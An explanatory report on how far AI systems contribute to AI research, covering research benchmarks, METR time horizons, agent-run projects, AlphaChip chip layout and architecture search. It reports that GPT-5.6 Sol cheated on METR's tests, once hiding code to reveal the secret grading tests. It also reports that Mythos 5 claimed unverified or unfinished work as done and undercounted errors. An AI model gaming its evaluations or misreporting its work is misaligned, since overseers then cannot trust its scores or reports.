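Surveys and trials are hard to interpret because people change what they work on once they have better tools. A laboratory can avoid this problem by giving every new model the same task under the same conditions. If the score rises from one generation to the next, the models must have improved at that task.

Fixed tasks also have drawbacks. Once models reach the maximum score, the task can no longer distinguish between them. Developers may also train their models on similar tasks, which can make scores rise faster than general ability. Finally, the task must produce a result that can be scored the same way every time, which rules out much of what researchers do.

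### Making training code faster

Anthropic has tested successive Claude models on a program that trains a small AI model. Claude has to make the program as fast as possible, and the program must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, as in a small-scale version of experimental research. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance.

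| Who did the task | Date | Speed-up | New time for a 100-minute run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 3 times | 33 minutes |
| Skilled human, in four to eight hours | not given | about 4 times | 25 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 52 times | 1.9 minutes |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | about 70 times | 1.4 minutes |

The Mythos 5 figure comes from Data Science Dojo, which attributes it to Anthropic's documentation for the model. The others are Anthropic's own.

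Anthropic concluded that Claude had become superhuman at this part of research in under a year. But the human figure is what a skilled researcher could achieve in a working day or less. A person with several weeks would presumably get further, so the comparison shows a large advantage in speed more clearly than any advantage in skill.

Anthropic also warns against reading the multiple as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. A program that uses only 1% of the processor's capacity could become 100 times as fast, a far larger gain than is possible for one that already runs efficiently. Laboratories also have AI optimise production kernels, but engineers have already tuned the code it starts from.

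The multiple is also hard to interpret at high values. It grew about 17-fold in the 11 months to April 2026, or roughly 30% a month. Over the next two months it grew by about 16% a month, which would shorten what was originally a 100-minute run by only another half a minute. Progress may have slowed, or there may have been little left to improve in the program.

The series may end there. In June 2026 Anthropic said it ran the test for every model it released. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, recent models had by September passed the highest human baselines on many of its automated AI research tests, and Anthropic didn't run those tests on Mythos 5.1. Those tests probably include this one.

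### Choosing the next step

Research also involves deciding what to try next, and Anthropic tested this on records of its own staff's work. It collected Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session it found a moment when the researcher took a detour that sent the work off course for a while. The test then had three steps:

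1. Anthropic showed a model only the work from before the detour.
2. The model proposed what to do next.
3. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in 51% of 129 such moments, and that of Mythos Preview, from April 2026, in 64%. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

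Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, which made it easier for Mythos Preview to do better. The 64% therefore doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. As a check, the company ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

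How a model would compare with researchers over a whole project depends on how often the researchers go wrong. If a tenth of their decisions were detours and the rest were like the second set, Mythos Preview would have the better suggestion about 24% of the time (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). For it to have the better suggestion half of the time, detours would have to make up more than two thirds of all decisions. These estimates are rough because many ordinary decisions belong in neither set and the 20% isn't specific to Mythos Preview.

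The second set is also some evidence against the concern that a Claude judge favours Claude, since a strongly biased judge would probably have preferred the models' suggestions there too. The effect of hindsight is harder to remove, because the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to guess the result of the model's suggestion, which nobody had tried. Hindsight probably raises the 64%, because the researcher's step had gone badly in those cases, and lowers the 20%, because it had gone well.

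The rise from 51% to 64% is more reliable than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments. A model that can improve on a researcher's bad decisions is useful only if someone can recognise those decisions when they are made. A lab that always followed Mythos Preview's suggestion would often replace a good choice with a worse one.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon puts models of very different ability on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this was difficult because no single benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR combined three sets of tasks. The shortest take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the longest are research problems that most experts can make progress on in eight hours.

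METR measures a task's difficulty by how long human experts take to do it. It then works out how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. By this measure, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of 12 hours. Anthropic estimates that this length has recently doubled roughly every four months, whereas it used to double every seven.

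A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. A researcher who needs the agent to succeed 80% of the time would therefore have to give it tasks less than a tenth as long.

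By spring 2026 METR was running out of tasks, and Mythos Preview's time horizon of at least 16 hours was at the upper end of what METR could measure. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark it.

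METR updated its tests in a November post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

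The longer tasks raise the limit well beyond 16 hours, but they also make the scale less reliable. Newsroom America describes the human completion times for these tasks as estimates, presumably because few people will spend weeks on a test task. If the estimates for the longest tasks were twice the true times, the newest models' horizons could be up to twice as long as they should be, an error equal to about 3.6 months of progress.

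### Tests that still separate the newest models

Anthropic has built a harder test, called CoBench, from problems that its engineers solved. A model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and has to find the root cause of a fault without seeing anything written later. Another model marks the answer against the cause that the engineers found.

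This is closer to a laboratory's daily work than speeding up a small program is, and current models are still below the maximum score. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and it treats Mythos 5.1's result as evidence that the model can't. Mythos 5.1 scored better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model.

That ranking conflicts with the impression of Anthropic's staff, who found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. The company suggests that the newer model may have run shorter investigations for the same budget. A fixed budget keeps the comparison fair, but a model's score can then reflect how it uses the budget as well as what it can do.

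METR's tests of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic quotes in its system card, show a clearer pattern. METR gave the model three kinds of work:

- Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of the contest to train a small language model quickly, with extra constraints.
- Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.
- Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of conceptual arguments that people have rated.

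Mythos 5.1 generally outperformed public models. Its speedrun result was much better than those of Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but it remained below expert level on the other two tests, which need the most judgment. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models on tasks much like the speedrun. If so, part of the improvement would come from practice, and an above-trend score wouldn't show an equal gain in research ability.

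Later in September, METR (2026) included the speedrun and the conceptual arguments again among five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic rated its AI research abilities at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, but still far from those of the company's own scientists and engineers. Anthropic said external testing was consistent with this rating.

METR's November update added more tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. The staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. This test can't yet distinguish between models because they all scored zero, but it leaves plenty of room to record improvement. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

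### Agents that run whole projects

Some tests give agents a whole research project, because research involves many decisions in a row. In April 2026 Anthropic published one in which Claude-powered agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with each other and tried again.

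Anthropic measured how much of the gap the agents closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Suppose these were 60% and 80%. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, which would mean a score of 64.6%. The agents closed 97%, which would mean a score of 79.4%.

The agents also worked much longer, for 800 hours in total, while two people working a normal week put in about 80. The researchers might have closed much more of the gap with ten times as long, so the result doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person. But at the price of the agents' computing, a laboratory could afford many such projects.

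A more serious caveat is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents that test many ideas against one score may find methods that suit the particular models and data in the experiment, which could have happened here. A method that closes 40% of the gap both in a small experiment and at full scale is more useful for the next frontier model than one that closes 97% in the small experiment but little at full scale.

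Anthropic describes this as an open-ended project that Claude ran from end to end. Its agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) class the project with tasks that a computer can score. They argue that agents can't find good hypotheses, or recognise that an approach has failed, just by raising a score.

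Conference reviewers can also judge research done by AI. A system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But Kirgis and colleagues consider blind review a weak measure. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes.

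They therefore used what they call shadow evaluations, the method behind the two agent-written papers that the original researchers firmly rejected. One research question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question with a budget of $3,000 for model use, plus credits for running experiments.

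The agents handled the engineering well. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for more readable text. This surprised the team, because before the experiment 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

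The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with hypotheses similar to the original authors', but dropped them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer objected that a few unsuccessful signals couldn't show that no useful signal existed.

More resources probably wouldn't have helped. One agent had set aside 42 hours to explore ideas but settled on a method after five, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers inside the system rejected the drafts in every round, but their criticism didn't help. Those rejections don't prove that the reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

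The team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem isn't specific to Claude. The laboratories have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of these on more papers. They can't keep reusing the same questions, because models can look up the answers once the original papers are public, and one already is. New papers avoid this problem, but then the models aren't all tested on the same work.

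It is also unclear how much these failures matter to a frontier laboratory. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a known score. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress is incremental, made by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that's right, agents that can't write a publishable paper could still do most of the work on the next model. But even incremental work requires someone to decide which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, and the agents were bad at both.

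### From ability to use

These tests measure what a model can do alone on a clear task. A laboratory's results depend on how its staff use the model, and the model may contribute more or less than the tests suggest.

METR thinks that a significant part of AI research happens with sparser and more expensive feedback than most tests provide, which is one reason to expect less of agents in real research than in tests. An agent speeding up a small program can time every version, while a team deciding what to put into a large training run may wait weeks for one clear answer.

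Automatic marking also protects a test from an agent's false claims, but in real work a person often has to catch them. Anthropic used Claude to search 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 for problems. It found 41 cases in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and 16 in which it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one case, the model was monitoring a software release and said it was working properly after checking for only one type of error. After people noticed the problem, the model undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. No speed-up score includes the time staff spend on such mistakes.

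An agent that fails alone may still do well when working with a researcher. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, although Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document published with the model doesn't mention this. Such help is compatible with the finding that OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

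OpenAI's staff described a division of labour much like the one in the tests. They said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas, while models helped carry them out. Some pre-training researchers had developed solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

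A high score on a well-defined task is therefore a poor guide to AI's share of the work. In April 2026 Mythos Preview achieved 13 times the speed-up Anthropic expects a skilled person to achieve in a day, yet in August Claude led only 26% of the company's research and development. A better sign that the human share is about to shrink would be progress on judgment, such as an agent-written paper that the original researchers would accept, or a clear rise in the 20% that models score when the researcher has already chosen well.

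## AI in chip design

Tests on fixed tasks measure what a model could contribute to the next model. Chip design provides some evidence of how much AI work ends up in a finished product. Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs) for training and running AI models such as Gemini. It has published how many parts of three successive TPUs its AI software laid out, and how those layouts compared with its engineers' layouts. Few published records compare human and AI work on the same job over several generations.

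Outside researchers dispute how good the AI layouts are, though, and a better chip takes years to affect a model.

### From a specification to a working chip

Designing a chip takes roughly seven steps, and engineers often have to go back to an earlier one when a later one fails.

1. Architects write a specification of what the chip should compute, how much memory it needs and how much power it may use.
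2. Engineers describe the circuits in code, using a hardware description language such as Verilog.
3. Other engineers verify the code by simulating it, because nobody can patch a finished chip the way they would patch a program.
4. Logic synthesis software turns the code into a netlist, which lists the components and the connections between them.
5. In floorplanning, engineers decide where the large components go. These are called macros and are often pieces of memory.
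6. Software places the small components, called standard cells, in the remaining space and routes the wires.
7. The company sends the design to a factory (engineers call this taping out), and the factory makes the chip.

Software without machine learning has long done most of steps 4 and 6. Google's layout method does step 5. Language models can help with steps 2 and 3 because both involve writing code. Google has used its AlphaEvolve system to change a TPU circuit at step 2.

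Floorplanning used to be slow because engineers worked by trial and error. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) reports that engineers wait up to 72 hours for design software to evaluate a single layout. They then adjust the layout and try again, which can take months.

Even so, floorplanning is only part of the delay between a design idea and its effect on a model. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues wrote in an earlier preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), that chips take years to design, so engineers have to guess what AI models will need two to five years later. If a chip takes 30 months from specification to data centre and floorplanning takes 3 of them, instant floorplanning would cut the total to 27 months.

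Improvements to earlier steps in chip design take longer to affect model training. A change to the circuit code has to go through verification, layout and manufacture before it can speed up a training run. A better floorplan only has to go through layout and manufacture, but even that can take years. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that AI layouts taped out in October 2022 went into Trillium, which was still Google's newest public TPU in November 2024. Anthropic finished three training runs between July and October 2026, and at that pace a laboratory could train a dozen models in two years.

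### Floorplanning as a game

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores, and each block needs its own floorplan. Google's method, which it later named AlphaChip, treats floorplanning a block as a board game. A neural network learns the game by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score at the end.

The state includes the netlist, the macros already placed, and the size and type of the next macro. An action puts that macro on one cell of a grid, and the rules exclude cells where it would overlap an obstacle or pack components too tightly. The network places the large macros first, since they are the hardest to fit in later. After all the macros are placed, a simpler program spreads out the standard cells by treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together.

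Placing 1,000 groups of components on a chip divided into 1,000 grid cells allows more than 10^2,500 layouts, compared with about 10^360 positions in Go.

Every move except the last earns a reward of zero. The last one earns

R = −wirelength − λ × congestion − γ × density

Wirelength is estimated because the wires don't exist yet. For each set of pins that need connecting, the program draws the smallest rectangle around them and adds the rectangle's width to its height. Three pins at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6) need a rectangle 3 wide and 5 high, so their estimated wirelength is 8. Congestion measures how full of wires the most crowded parts of the grid would be, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. In the 2021 paper, the weights λ and γ were both 0.01.

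These three quantities are proxies for what engineers ultimately want, which is a chip that is fast, small and uses little power. The design software that calculates speed, size and power use takes hours per layout, sometimes more than a day, and training the network takes hundreds of thousands of examples. At one hour each, 100,000 evaluations would take more than 11 years. Mirhoseini and colleagues therefore chose a reward that takes milliseconds to calculate, hoping it would correlate with these measures.

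Unlike earlier layout software, the network can learn from laying out other blocks. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained it on 20 other blocks for 48 hours. It could then lay out a new block in under a second, or produce a better layout after up to six more hours of training on that block. For new TPUs, it trains on blocks from previous generations, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

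*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) argues that the network learns slowly because it gets no feedback until a layout is complete, and that the reward leaves out things a good layout depends on, such as power delivery. It favours learning the reward from layouts by human experts. An AI that learned this way could place every macro by itself while still getting much of its skill from people.

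### Google's figures for three generations of chips

The 2021 paper compared AlphaChip with human engineers on five TPU blocks. AlphaChip's slowest signal was less late in all five, but the total lateness of all signals was worse in three. Its layouts used less power in three blocks and less wire in three, and averaged about 2.3% less wire across all five. The paper's description of the results as "superior or comparable" seems fair for most of these figures, though horizontal congestion was worse in four blocks.

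Google later published figures for the chips it made. In the table, the dates and block counts come from Goldie and colleagues, and the wire savings come from The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*.

| Chip | AI layouts taped out | Blocks AI laid out | Wire compared with human layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 | 3.2% less |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 | not given |
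| Trillium | October 2022 | 25 | 6.2% less |

AlphaChip's contribution and its advantage over Google's engineers both grew by this measure. In 2024, Google also adopted seven AlphaChip layouts for Axion, a general-purpose processor.

Part of the rise from 10 blocks to 25 may have come from the TPU team's growing trust in AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues write that they had to work for a long time before the team would use AlphaChip's layouts, even after it was beating human experts on the usual measures. The team had good reason to be careful, because mistakes in a chip can be very expensive. The rise therefore reflects the engineers' willingness to use AI as well as its ability, as a rise in Anthropic's automation index would.

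The wire savings could also depend on which blocks Google counts. Suppose AlphaChip used 6% less wire than people on 25 blocks and 6% more on another 15, and engineers kept the better layout each time. AlphaChip's average saving would be 6% on the 25 blocks where engineers kept its layout, but only 1.5% across all 40 of its layouts. Google could settle this by publishing the comparison for every block AlphaChip attempted.

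The block counts seem to stop at Trillium. Google has since produced Ironwood and, in April 2026, announced two eighth-generation chips, the 8t for training models and the 8i for running them. According to The Insider's *Google выпустила два новых чипа для ИИ, значительно превосходящих предшественников по энергоэффективности*, the 8t delivers nearly three times as much performance for its price as Ironwood. Without block counts for these chips, nobody outside Google can tell whether AI now lays out an entire TPU or its share of the layout has stopped growing.

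### The dispute over AlphaChip

Other researchers couldn't repeat Google's experiment exactly because the TPU blocks are secret, so a team at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method on public designs instead. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared the method with human experts, commercial software and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s. Annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements, but it also accepts some changes for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre layout.

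In the team's first tests, both annealing and commercial software did better than Google's code. Goldie and colleagues replied that the team hadn't really tested their method, because it had skipped the practice stage, used 26 processes instead of 512 to collect experience, and stopped training too early. They also said the test chips used older manufacturing technologies, which pose different layout problems from those of a modern TPU.

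The first objection is serious because, on one public processor, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the result that a pre-trained network reached in 6.

The San Diego team has since redone the work. They started from the pre-trained network that Google released in August 2024, used 256 processes to collect training data, doubled the recommended amount of training and added designs for a 7-nanometre technology, which is much closer to a modern TPU's. AlphaChip earned a better reward on Google's public example than Google's reference result, so the team was probably running it correctly. Simulated annealing still earned the best reward in six of nine cases, and pre-trained AlphaChip did in two.

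The results for three open-source processor designs in an older 45-nanometre technology look very different from Google's. The table compares the wire length in each finished layout with the wire length in the human expert's layout.

| Design | AlphaChip, with practice | Annealing | Commercial software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 7% more | 15% less | 13% less |
| BlackParrot | 28% more | 12% more | 11% less |
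| MemPool Group | 5% more | 7% more | 4% less |

AlphaChip also cost much more to run than annealing. For BlackParrot, it ran for 64 hours on machines that would cost about $33 an hour to rent, or roughly $2,100 in total, compared with about $36 for annealing. The human experts took less than 12 hours per design, whereas Google described months of work for its own chips.

BlackParrot also shows how poorly the reward can track what engineers want. Cheng and colleagues used weights of 0.5 for congestion and density, which gave AlphaChip's layout a cost of 0.97 and the human one 1.26, so AlphaChip's layout scored clearly better on its own measure. But after the design software had routed the wires, the human layout had 22% less wire, used 2% less power, and had about a fifth of AlphaChip's total signal delay beyond the chip's time limit. Goldie and colleagues accept that the correlation between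 the reward and the final results can be weak. They rightly answer that this is common in machine learning, but engineers still need a layout that does well on the final results.

The new tests don't refute all of Google's defence. Google pre-trained its released network on TPU blocks, and it recommends pre-training on blocks similar to the ones that need a layout. The San Diego team did its own pre-training only for versions of Ariane, because it took so long, and the resulting networks did worse than Google's. AlphaChip could be good at laying out TPUs after years of training on them, but mediocre on other chips.

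Google also ran an internal test in May 2020, in which the engineer responsible for each of 20 TPU blocks ranked anonymous layouts by their final results, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and it beat another on 15 and lost on 1. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. The test was sensibly designed, but licences prevent Google from naming the programs or publishing the comparison, and the software may have improved since.

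Much of the public argument has been about the 2021 paper itself. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, says the paper reported results for five blocks out of many, gave no sizes or shapes for their macros, and didn't describe the human designers or how much effort they made. The headline claim of "under six hours" also left out 48 hours of pre-training. Markov adds that some of the timing gains may be noise, since timing varies a lot between runs and the reward doesn't include it.

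Markov went further and questioned the paper's integrity, repeating allegations of fraud from a court case. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. *Nature* added a warning to the paper in September 2023 and reviewed it again. Goldie and colleagues say the editor concluded that little needed correcting. A year later the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by the paper's authors. Markov says the addendum resolved none of the main concerns. An article that introduced the paper in the same issue has been retracted by its author.

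Almost everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Goldie and Mirhoseini led the work they are defending. They say that Markov held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he had co-written one of the two studies he relied on. A leading member of the San Diego team helped create RePlAce, a program that Google claimed to have beaten. The San Diego results deserve the most weight because the team has published its scripts and data, so anyone with the right software licences can check most of the results.

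The dispute matters less for AI's share of the work than for its uplift over the best alternative. Even if annealing would have done just as well, AI laid out 25 blocks of Trillium, so engineers didn't have to. In that case, though, AI provided no uplift, because Google gained nothing from using it instead of older software.

### AlphaEvolve and faster kernels

AlphaEvolve, which Google introduced in 2025, uses large language models to rewrite code, so it is closer to the loop in which one model helps build the next. But a person has to set it up. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a paper on computing on encrypted data, explains that a programmer supplies expert instructions for the task, a first version of the code, and an evaluator that scores any new version.

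The system then works in a loop. It picks earlier programs and prompts from its stores, asks the language models for changes, compiles the results, runs them through the evaluator and keeps only the best programs that still work correctly. It also keeps some variety, for example by letting separate populations of programs develop side by side, so that one early success doesn't crowd out better ideas.

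Chip work suits this method because a computer can check the answers. For example, it can test whether a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, gives the right result, and measure how long it takes to run. Google reports that AlphaEvolve simplified a TPU circuit and sped up kernels used in training Gemini, which shortened the training.

By Amdahl's law, speeding up one kernel shortens a training run only a little, because the kernel takes up only a small part of the run. If a kernel takes up 5% of training time and becomes 1.25 times as fast, it takes up 4% of the original time, and the run becomes 1% shorter. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as estimated, a 1% saving is worth about three days of progress. Many such savings could add up, especially if they are easy to find.

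Improvements to kernels affect models much sooner than improvements to circuits do. A laboratory can use a faster kernel in its next training run once engineers have tested it, perhaps within weeks. If a Gemini model suggests a change that makes training cheaper, the next Gemini can benefit. A simpler TPU circuit can't be used until the rest of the chip has been designed and the chip has been manufactured, and by then several later models may have replaced the one that suggested it.

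People still decide which kernel to improve, and they write the evaluator. If the evaluator tests only one input size, the search may find a kernel that is fast for that size but slow for others.

### What share of a chip AI designs

The AlphaChip layouts are the strongest evidence here because Google manufactured the chips and uses them in its data centres. Other claims are harder to weigh because they are companies' accounts of their own work, and a company has good reason to mention the circuits AI improved and leave out the ones it didn't. The chipmaker MediaTek says it has extended AlphaChip to speed up work on its most advanced chips. Nvidia has used reinforcement learning to design arithmetic circuits, and OpenAI has described using its models to help design its own chip.

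In 2026 researchers also had agents design whole processors. Designing a whole processor would give AI a much larger share of the design work than placing macros, since it includes the early steps where people make most of the choices. But such a design remains a demonstration until somebody manufactures it and runs real software on it, and even a working chip might be far too slow to train a frontier model.

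AI's share of Trillium's design is hard to calculate, even for floorplanning alone. Goldie and colleagues say that AI has laid out a growing proportion of the blocks in each generation, but they don't say how many blocks there are in total. The 25 blocks AI laid out for Trillium would be half of the total if the chip had 50 and a quarter if it had 100. Counting blocks also ignores differences in their size.

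AI's share of the whole chip design would be smaller than its share of floorplanning. If floorplanning takes 10% of the engineers' hours on a chip and AI does half of it, AI's share of the design work is 5%, before counting the time people spend checking its layouts. Google hasn't published the hours, so the true figure could be lower or higher.

The effect on the finished chip is uncertain too. Shorter wires tend to save power and let signals arrive sooner, but not in proportion. In the San Diego team's three designs, AlphaChip's layouts had 5 to 28% more wire than the human ones but used only 0.5 to 2% more power. If TPUs behave similarly, Trillium's 6.2% reduction in wire probably cut power in the affected blocks by one or two percent at most. The comparison is rough because those designs used an older technology, and a better layout may also have let the chip run faster. Even so, AI's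 layouts probably explain little of the improvement from one TPU generation to the next.

AlphaEvolve and coding agents improve when their underlying language models do. AlphaChip is a specialised network that can only lay out chips, so it can speed up the development of frontier models such as Gemini, but more capable models don't improve it in return. A laboratory measuring how far its chips contribute to recursive self-improvement would have to count the two kinds of AI separately.

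## AI in architecture search

A neural network's architecture is its design, which covers how many layers it has, what each layer calculates and how the layers connect. Training then sets the weights. Architecture search automates part of the design work. A better architecture can go into the next training run, while a better chip can take years to affect a model. The modern version of architecture search is about ten years old, and researchers still disagree about how much of its results are due to the search itself.

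### Search spaces, methods and estimates

Let *a* be an architecture and *w* its weights. L_train is the network's error on the data it trains on, and L_val is its error on validation data that the researchers hold back. The search looks for

a* = argmin over a in A of L_val(a, w*(a)), where w*(a) = argmin over w of L_train(a, w)

For each candidate, training finds the weights with the lowest training error. The search then picks the candidate that does best on the validation data, so a network isn't chosen just for memorising its training examples. Testing a candidate properly takes a whole training run, so the search takes a lot of compute.

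Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide the problem into three parts:

- The search space, A in the formula, is the set of architectures that the search may consider.
- The search method picks which candidates to try.
- The evaluation method estimates how good each candidate is, either by training it fully or by some cheaper test.

Traditionally, people define the search space, and in doing so they do part of the design. A search can't find a good architecture outside its space, and if every option in the space is good, even a poor search will do well.

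Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows how much of an architecture search people can decide in advance. At Google, they trained a small network, the controller, to write image-recognition architectures one choice at a time. For each layer, the controller chose the filter height, filter width and number of filters from four options each. That gives 64 versions of a layer and about 10^27 versions of a 15-layer network, before counting the connections between layers. But all of them belonged to a family of networks that people had already developed for images. People also set the depth, starting at 6 layers and adding 2 after every 1,600 candidates.

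Reinforcement learning trained the controller, with a reward based on each network's validation accuracy. The best of 12,800 candidate designs had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. It classified 9 more of the 10,000 test images correctly than the best earlier model of a similar kind. The search used 800 GPUs (the chips that usually train neural networks) for three to four weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018).

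Later methods cut the compute needed for a search by a factor of 10 to 1,000. With weight sharing, researchers train one large network that contains all the candidates, and each candidate uses weights from that network. The search can then take about as much compute as training a single architecture, though the estimates of quality are less accurate. Gradient methods such as DARTS replace a choice between operations with an adjustable mixture of them, tune the mixture through ordinary training, and keep the operations with the largest shares at the end.

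Google also applied search to more practical designs. For EfficientNet, in 2019, a search found a small image network and people devised a rule for enlarging it. The Evolved Transformer, also from 2019, came from an evolutionary search that started with the Transformer, the human design behind most language models. In 2021 the Primer project used search to change a language model's basic operations. Most of the benefit came from two simple changes, one of which was squaring the output of ReLU, a function inside each layer.

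### The random-search critique

Li and Talwalkar tested how much the search method matters by replacing it with random choice. Their program drew architectures at random from the search space and stopped training the weak ones early. On the CIFAR-10 image task it reached an error rate of 2.85%, while ENAS, a leading search method, had reported 2.89%. On a standard language task it reached a perplexity of 56.4, against 56.3 for ENAS. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.) DARTS, another search method, did better than this program. But when they added weight sharing, random search gave the best result yet from architecture search on the language task and came close to DARTS on CIFAR-10.

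This changes who should get the credit. Suppose an ordinary hand-made network has an error rate of 5.0%, a typical random draw from the search space has 3.3%, the best of many random draws has 2.9%, and a learned search finds one with 2.8%. Of the 2.2-point improvement, 1.7 points come from the people who designed the search space, 0.4 from trying many candidates, and only 0.1 from the learned search. Trying many candidates is still automation, but it takes computing power rather than intelligence. The same question of credit arises in the dispute over AlphaChip and simulated annealing.

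Many of the published gains were also hard to check. Li and Talwalkar looked at 12 papers on new search methods published at leading conferences since 2018, and none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Most reported only the best architecture, apparently from a single search.

### Language models as designers

A language model can write new code for a layer, so nobody has to list the options in advance. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that applies this approach to attention, the part of a language model that lets each word draw on earlier ones. The computation needed for full attention grows with the square of the text's length, while linear attention is an approximation whose computation grows in proportion to the length.

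People set the goal of improving on DeltaNet, a linear-attention design, wrote the scoring rule, and condensed about 100 research papers into notes for the system. OpenAI's models then proposed architectures, wrote the code, fixed errors and analysed the results. The score gave equal weight to training loss, benchmark results and a language model's rating of the design.

| Stage | Size of each network | Candidates tested | Candidates that passed |
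|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million weights | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| Verification | 340 million weights | about 150 | 105 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion weights | 5 | no pass mark |

The claim of 105 "state-of-the-art" architectures is based on the middle row. In the final test, the best design averaged 52.0% over 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, a strong human design. Xu and colleagues correctly describe the best design's gain over DeltaNet as nearly three times Mamba2's, but this makes an improvement of one percentage point sound larger. The weakest of the five finalists scored 51.1%, below Mamba2.

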